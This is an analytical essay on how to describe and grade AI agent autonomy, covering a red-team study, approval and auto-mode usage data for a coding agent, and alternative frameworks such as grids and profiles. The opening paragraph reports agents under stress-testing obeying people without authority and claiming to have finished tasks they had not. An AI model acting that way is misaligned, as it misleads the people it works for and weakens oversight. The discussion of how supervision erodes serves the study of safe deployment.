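People can also give an agent more autonomy than it can handle. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Agents of Chaos* to see what would go wrong. They gave AI agents email accounts, long-term memory and unrestricted use of the command line on isolated machines, and let the agents rewrite their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

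Despite these wide permissions, Shapira and colleagues placed the agents at only Level 2 on Mirsky's scale from 0 to 5. The agents could carry out tasks such as sending emails, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner, which Level 3 requires. The low rating was a reason for concern, because the agents had too little judgement for the access they were given. A manager who saw only "Level 2" might wrongly assume that such an agent had limited access and could do little harm.

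The agents also seldom used the freedom they had, and usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this. The experiment can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, since the researchers were trying to cause failures. But it does show that a system can have broad permission to act while lacking judgement and initiative. A ceiling like ExxonMobil's would have guarded against this mismatch by requiring someone to assess the agents' abilities before deciding what to allow.

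### Promotion, one skill at a time

Zheng and colleagues explain how to choose a level but say less about when to change it. Weber and Taneja (2026) propose rules for this in *The Digital Apprentice*. Their agent has a separate level for each skill. At first, it only watches a professional work. It then produces drafts that the professional reviews in full, and later prepares work that takes effect once the professional approves it. At the top level, it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and the professional handles exceptions.

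The main evidence for promotion is the correction rate:

ρ = (outputs that a person had to correct) / (all outputs in the batch)

After the initial watching stage, a skill qualifies for promotion if its correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier and within a fixed limit. If the organisation has a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough outputs must pass that too. The skill moves up only after a person authorises the promotion and the system records it. The system demotes a skill automatically if corrections become too frequent or the agent meets cases too different from those it knows.

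Suppose a solicitor's agent drafts letters in batches of 50, and the limit on corrections is 5%. Three batches ago the solicitor corrected six letters (12%), and in the latest batch two (4%). Letter-writing now qualifies for promotion, and the solicitor can authorise the promotion while still reviewing all fee estimates. If the rule is applied literally, though, a skill that needed no corrections from the start could never qualify, because a rate of zero can't fall.

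A low correction rate may also mean that the solicitor has stopped reading the letters. Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend planted checks, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi do for reviewers of AI agents. Weber and Taneja's pilot tested how to measure quality but did not test the promotion rule, so it provides no evidence about whether supervisors would use their right to refuse.

The word "promotion" brings back some of the upward direction that critics object to. In most careers, promotion is a reward, and someone who remained an apprentice for thirty years would seem to have failed. Zheng and colleagues also use job titles for levels of capability, from "junior operator" and "senior operator" to "plant manager". They use a separate scale for permission, so a senior operator can stay at A2, but the title makes that sound like a waste of talent.

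The rules of *The Digital Apprentice* also slightly favour more autonomy, because they don't require anyone to consider whether the agent needs it. The solicitor may receive a year of perfect drafts and still want to read every letter that goes out under the firm's name. Under these rules, the solicitor would have to keep declining a promotion that the agent's figures support. Security clearances are a better model here, because officials usually consider both whether someone is trustworthy and whether that person needs the information. A promotion rule could include a similar test of need.

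But this direction is much weaker than the one the endpoint critique describes. People promote one skill at a time, and the system can reverse the promotion without their approval. The top level still includes monitoring and a person who can intervene. Weber and Taneja also reject autonomy as the measure of success and prefer to judge an agent by how far it extends the reach of human expertise.

### How people supervise coding agents

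The best data on how people make this choice come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use from late 2025 to early 2026, when users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

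Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. If so, they give up one kind of control but use another more, and a ladder based only on approvals would exaggerate the change. Another possible explanation is that the experienced users may have worked differently from the beginning. All the users had signed up within the previous few months, so anyone who had already reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user.

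Supervision also depended on the task. For agents that customers had built with its models, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of individual actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore supervise least closely where the work is hardest to check, without having decided that it needs less supervision. Anthropic used Claude to make these estimates, and couldn't see checks that its customers carried out elsewhere.

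Most turns in Claude Code were short, with a median of around 45 seconds. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks were probably part of the cause. This supports the view that autonomy depends on more than capability.

Anthropic also concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang" and writes that the freedom people allow "lags behind", which implies that it is expected to catch up. Zheng and colleagues describe the same kind of gap as a choice. Either description could also apply to NASA's close supervision of its Mars rovers. The usage figures aren't enough to determine which description is right, because they don't include users' reasons for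 allowing as much autonomy as they do. Anthropic also sells the agent, so its usage counts deserve more trust than its wording.

### Habit, cost and competition

By the summer of 2026, many users were no longer making much of a choice each time the agent asked for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably for harmless commands, so the rate would be fairly high even if users were careful. But Anthropic thinks many people were approving by reflex.

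The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. People can have an opinion about a plan, such as which approach to take, while a single command often looks much like the one before it. In the terms used by Feng and colleagues, these users seem to have been more active as consultants than as approvers. Asking people a few substantial questions may therefore keep them more involved than asking for permission at every step. This would not solve the problem of a dangerous command within a sensible plan.

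Many users had also arranged to see fewer requests. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can do nearly anything a command can. Some in the latter group may have thought the permission was narrow. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

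A strict setting can lead to less supervision than a looser one. Gusto, one of Anthropic's business customers, found that constant approval requests were driving its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. An organisation that chooses a low level of autonomy may therefore get a much higher one in practice, unless the approvals are few enough for people to tolerate.

The time spent on approvals adds to this pressure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, observes that checking every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once. If a developer supervises five agents that each ask for permission every two minutes, and each request takes 20 seconds to read properly, the developer will spend 100 of every 120 seconds reading requests, compared with 20 seconds for one agent.

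The evidence about competition is thinner. In Anthropic's "auto mode", a second AI model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. Anthropic reports that, among teams and larger organisations that adopted the mode, its users submitted about 25% more sets of code changes. Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned people to the mode at random, so the most productive developers may have been the most eager to try it. Even without a controlled experiment, though, managers may worry that rivals are working faster. OpenAI offers a similar mode in its coding agent, so an AI company that insisted on manual approval would probably lose some customers.

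Law can push in the other direction. Safin and Balta point out that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, and that data protection law limits what agents may see. Such rules limit how much autonomy organisations can give AI, but they also protect those that want to keep people involved from rivals that would save money by leaving them out.

### Who makes the choice

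Claude Code's settings are good evidence for the main claim of Feng and colleagues, because they let the same agent work with very different amounts of supervision. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, from asking before most actions to running almost everything without a check. Users can switch between them during a session without changing the model's capability.

But the phrase "chosen for each deployment" leaves open who chooses. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new sessions on several of its plans. People who had already set a different mode kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them whether they wanted to switch. Later versions start in auto mode more widely. People who had never changed the setting now had a more autonomous agent because Anthropic had changed the default. Employers can also make this choice, as Garner Health, another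 customer, did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

Developers also influence autonomy through training. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If Anthropic trained its models to ask less, every user's agent would act more independently, even if nobody changed a setting.

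A default still leaves people free to choose another mode, and auto mode may suit many of them better than approval requests they no longer read. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems a business depends on. Users who start in auto mode have to remember to switch out of it before making such a change.

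## Other ways to describe how independently a system acts

Someone using a coding agent can look up its permission settings, but someone deciding whether to buy an agent for a company or allow one in a hospital has to rely on a description, usually a numbered level. Researchers have proposed several replacements, from reversing the numbering to dropping levels altogether. If the endpoint critique is right, a good replacement should remove the pull towards full autonomy rather than recreate it in another form.

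### Counting from the human end

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) also uses a single scale, but its Human Agency Scale grades how much a task needs a person rather than how independently the system acts. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input to do its best. At H3 the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either does alone. At H4 the agent can't complete the task without human input, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement.

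If this scale is read as a ladder, the top rung holds the tasks that machines are worst at doing alone. The authors reject that reading too, writing that higher levels are "not inherently better" and that developers should build fully autonomous agents for H1 tasks. But H3 is the only level whose definition includes a good result, which makes the middle of the scale sound preferable.

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations about 844 computer-based tasks. Participants first talked about their work in a short recorded interview, then rated only tasks they knew. 52 AI experts rated AI's ability to do the same tasks.

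Workers rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks overall, but for only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers' ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with the experts' ratings of what AI could do, so a company that automates whatever it can will often automate work that people would like to keep.

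The results on the Human Agency Scale are harder to interpret. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on about a quarter. Shao and colleagues call these the levels that workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and someone can think a task needs their help while wishing it didn't. Some of the gap between workers and experts may therefore reflect doubts about AI. Among workers who expressed worries in the interviews, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy or reliability, and 23% mentioned losing their jobs. The experts were also rating the AI of early 2025 and would probably give many tasks a lower level now.

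The survey still separates what AI can do from what workers want it to do, which an autonomy ladder treats as one. Tasks that AI can do but workers don't want it to do fall in what the survey calls the "red light" zone. The researchers also used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks. In 41% of the matches, workers had little desire for automation, whether or not AI could do the task.

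### Two axes and a preferred corner

Shneiderman replaces the ten-level scale with a grid that has computer automation on one axis and human control on the other, so designers can aim for a lot of both. He illustrates the grid with four ways to give pain relief to a hospital patient.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents overdoses | The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a suitable dose and explains the limits, and staff monitor the pumps from a control centre |
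| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | A machine sets the dose from the time of day and body sensors, which can't measure how much pain the patient feels |

The top right design shows how human control and automation can coexist. The patient decides when to ask for pain medication and the software decides how much to give, so neither has to give way. But if a patient in severe pain asks for more and the software refuses, one of them has to prevail, and that decision again involves a trade-off between human control and automation.

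Shneiderman says the goal is "often, but not always" the top right corner. He leaves the top left for things people want to master, such as playing the piano, and the bottom right for devices that must act instantly, such as airbags. He also marks excessive automation and excessive human control as danger zones. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so sure of its automatic flight-control software that they left it out of the pilots' manual. To prevent excessive human control, an aircraft's reverse thrusters won't engage until the wheels are on the ground.

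The grid removes the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. It still largely favours high automation, since Shneiderman places most trusted, reliable and safe systems on the right-hand side, where automation is high. He also expects some tasks to move down that side, towards less human control, as people understand them better, as happened with lifts. For cars, his goal for 2040 is high automation with high human control, but he expects drivers to do less and regional centres to supervise more. Whether this counts as high human control depends on whether it means control by the passenger or by the regional centre.

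Shneiderman's qualification is also easy to overlook. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) calls the top right of the grid the "ideal quadrant" and describes the bottom right as problematic, although he had put pacemakers there. Lassiter and Bent's summary of Google DeepMind's levels similarly left out a caveat, so using a grid instead of levels apparently doesn't prevent such omissions.

A more practical difficulty is that human control may decline in use. If the people who approve an agent's actions tire in the way that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe, a product designed for the top right of the chart, with high automation and high human control, may end up in the bottom right, with high automation but low human control. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control. Without them, a company can claim the top right for its product without evidence.

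### Four scales at once

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an agent by four scores, each from 0 to 5. One is autonomy, which uses a scale adapted from the SAE levels. Another is efficacy, the agent's effect on its surroundings. An agent that only observes scores 0 for efficacy. For other agents, the score rises by one with each step up in impact (minor, intermediate, comprehensive) and by one with each step up in environment (simulated, acting through people, physical). Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into parts, to generating new goals without limit. Generality runs from no useful ability, through mastery of one task, to every kind of human cognitive work.

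They profile four systems, including AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score. Their other scores show why regulators would treat them differently, since AlphaGo can affect only a game. The Waymo car scores highest for autonomy but below both language models for generality, so the profiles don't rank all four systems in a single order.

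A profile has no single top level, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make it hard to read high scores as praise, because they treat efficacy as a rough guide to risk and say that systems with the highest score need the most rigorous oversight. But they also define AI agents as systems capable of "increasingly complex and impactful" action across several domains with limited external control, so a system that scored 5 on everything would be the most complete agent. They also draw each profile as a four-sided shape, and people tend to see a bigger shape as a better one.

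The scores are also likely to rise together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to increase both autonomy and goal complexity. Lassiter and Bent add that most evaluations of autonomy, including this scale, rely on tests of capability. So the profile probably makes full autonomy look somewhat less like the natural endpoint, but makes greater general capability look more like one. This is still an improvement, because a regulator can see which score has risen. Profiles also change when a developer adds tools or finds a new use for a model, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest assessing each deployment regularly.

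### Where and when a system works

Another option is to state a system's operating conditions and say less about its level, as Stayton and Stilgoe proposed for cars. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extends the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks properly without knowing what it is for. If developers specify the conditions in which a system should work, auditors can look for hazards within those conditions and for ways the system might end up outside them.

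Khlaaf also argues that a system isn't safe merely because it does what its makers intended. For example, a self-driving car may have to get into the correct lane before a turn to serve its purpose. A separate safety requirement might protect other people by forbidding the car to change lanes if that would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply. A level of autonomy includes neither requirement.

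Describing a system by its operating conditions can also make one endpoint look natural, a system that works everywhere. SAE Level 5 is defined by this lack of limits. But a system can work in more places without less human involvement, since a company can expand a supervised service to ten more cities and supervise it in all of them. General-purpose AI also tends to start with fewer limits. A driverless taxi company begins in part of one city and expands, while a company that sells a general model may set few limits on its use and leave customers to add their own. When those customers specify operating conditions, they move the system further from unlimited use.

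### What people and machines need from each other

*Unsafe At Any Level*, the article that blames the SAE levels for some Tesla crashes, says designers should ask how a person and a system will work together, rather than who does what. It gives the example of an assignment for two people in which only your teammate has the instructions. Your teammate may become unable to go on, and you will then have to finish the work immediately and without warning. If the team fails, it is your fault. A description of who does what could make this sound like a reasonable division of labour.

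*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned that question into a method. It starts with interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other in shared work. Interdependence is "hard" when one party can't do something without the other, and "soft" when one party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning about a step.

The designers first break the work into small tasks and list the abilities each one needs. For each task, they use colours to rate how well each party could do it and how much the other could help. They then choose which kinds of help to support and work out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct. For example, if a robot can't always determine whether it can drive over a rock, it needs to request help at the right moment, the operator needs to see the rock, and the operator's answer has to change what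 the robot does.

The team used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. DARPA limited communications to encourage autonomy, but the team accepted a penalty for communicating more. The team came first with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39.

For the hose task, the team first automated the grasping and lifting as a fixed sequence. This kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator couldn't step in. The team then let the operator preview each step, and finally let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the contest, the robot ran about 50 such sequences during the hose tasks. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all of them.

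One victory can't show how much the method contributed, because the winners may also have had better walking software or a more skilful operator. They would also make some choices differently now. They didn't try to make the robot recognise the hose because they thought software would never do it as reliably as a person, but computer vision has improved greatly since then.

Of all the replacements, this one does the least to make full autonomy look like the goal. It has no levels, and designers can use it to reach different conclusions about different parts of the same job. For instance, the robot had to balance by itself because a delay of at least half a second made the operator's help almost useless. Even when a machine can do a task alone, the designers still have to ask whether a person's help could make it faster or more reliable.

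The method favours teamwork, though. Johnson and colleagues want robots to be less like independent machines and more like teammates. Shneiderman rejects that description because he thinks computers should support people and not be treated as partners. The method's colours range from essential help to impossible help, but no colour marks help that makes the result worse. A designer who used them for a system that spots fake hotel reviews could easily give a person a supporting role that lowered its accuracy. The method includes a later stage for testing such choices, but the designer would find the problem only by comparing the team with the machine alone.

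### A refund agent, described five ways

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to deal with complaints. The agent reads the customer's message, checks the order and issues refunds of up to £100 by itself. An employee must approve larger refunds. Staff can read the agent's reasons and switch it off. The table shows what each kind of description would add.

| Description | The refund agent | What a buyer or regulator learns | What they still have to ask |
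|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | Level 4, approver | Staff must approve some actions | Which actions, and how much money is involved |
| Position on Shneiderman's grid | High automation, fairly high human control | The shop claims to have kept control | Whether staff use that control, and what customers can do |
| Profile | Autonomy 4, efficacy 3, goal complexity 2, generality 2 | It is a narrow system with real effects | The refund limit and who is responsible for mistakes |
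| Operating conditions | Refunds up to £100 on orders from the past 60 days, and at most £5,000 a day in total | The most it can pay out without approval | Whether the approvals above £100 are careful |
| Interdependence | The employee sees the order, the complaint and the agent's reasons, and can change the amount | Whether the employee has enough information to decide | How this product compares with others |

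The single level comes from Feng and colleagues, and it fits only if the employee counts as the user. They define the user as whoever makes the request, which here is the customer, who approves nothing. The level also doesn't show how much money is at risk. If 300 people a day ask for refunds, an agent with only a £100 limit per refund could pay out £30,000 a day without approval. The daily cap of £5,000 therefore matters far more to the shop than the level does.

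Shneiderman's grid is more useful for prompting questions than for measuring control. A regulator who hears "high human control" can ask to see an employee overrule the agent. Safin and Balta's grid of autonomy and agency describes this agent more precisely. Payments are hard to undo, so they belong at the highest of the grid's five levels of agency. If the shop held each refund for a day so that staff could cancel it, the agent would drop to the fourth level, even though nobody had to approve the refunds. The grid would show the buyer this safeguard, which a ladder based on approvals can't record.

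The profile takes some guesswork. A refund moves money without a human intermediary, but it isn't a physical object, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three environments. An efficacy of 3 seems reasonable because they gave that score to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also act directly through other software. The generality score is helpful because it would be at least 3 if the shop had connected a general-purpose assistant to its payment system instead, and a regulator might then ask what else customers could persuade the assistant to do.

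None of these descriptions would show how often the agent wrongly refuses a refund. Turning down valid claims might save the shop a lot of money, and if the shop's aim was to cut costs, the agent would be working as intended. Khlaaf describes this gap between purpose and safety. A regulator would need to check a sample of refusals, whatever the agent's level or profile.

### The case for one number

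Only the first row of the table would fit on a label. Most people who deal with the refund agent will never read a list of operating conditions or an analysis of interdependence. A single number lets a buyer compare twenty products quickly and rule out most of them. SAE International gives clear communication as a purpose of its levels, and that purpose is reasonable even if the levels have often failed to achieve it.

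Regulators also need gradations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without them, the same rules would apply to very different agents, needlessly burdening some and leaving dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. They suggest that an agent at autonomy level 1 may need only periodic review, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

This is an argument for levels, but not necessarily for a single scale, since they want gradations on all four of theirs. Yet four scales with six levels each allow 1,296 profiles, and no regulator will write separate rules for each one. Somebody has to group the profiles into a few classes, which will probably be numbered.

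Readers will also simplify profiles for themselves, most easily by adding up the scores. This gives AlphaGo 7, ChatGPT-3.5 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 and the Waymo car 14. Ranking systems by these totals means almost nothing, because a point for generality and a point for efficacy measure different things. If people are going to use one number anyway, it is better for experts to choose one that suits the decision.

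A label could give the level number with its most important condition, such as "Level 4, refunds up to £100". That is still short, and it includes what most buyers would ask about first. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would do something similar.

A regulator could also number the precautions a system requires instead of its autonomy. Biosafety levels work this way, running from 1 to 4 according to the precautions a laboratory must take. A laboratory that works with baker's yeast at level 1 is not expected to move up to level 4, although some institutions are proud of having a level 4 laboratory.
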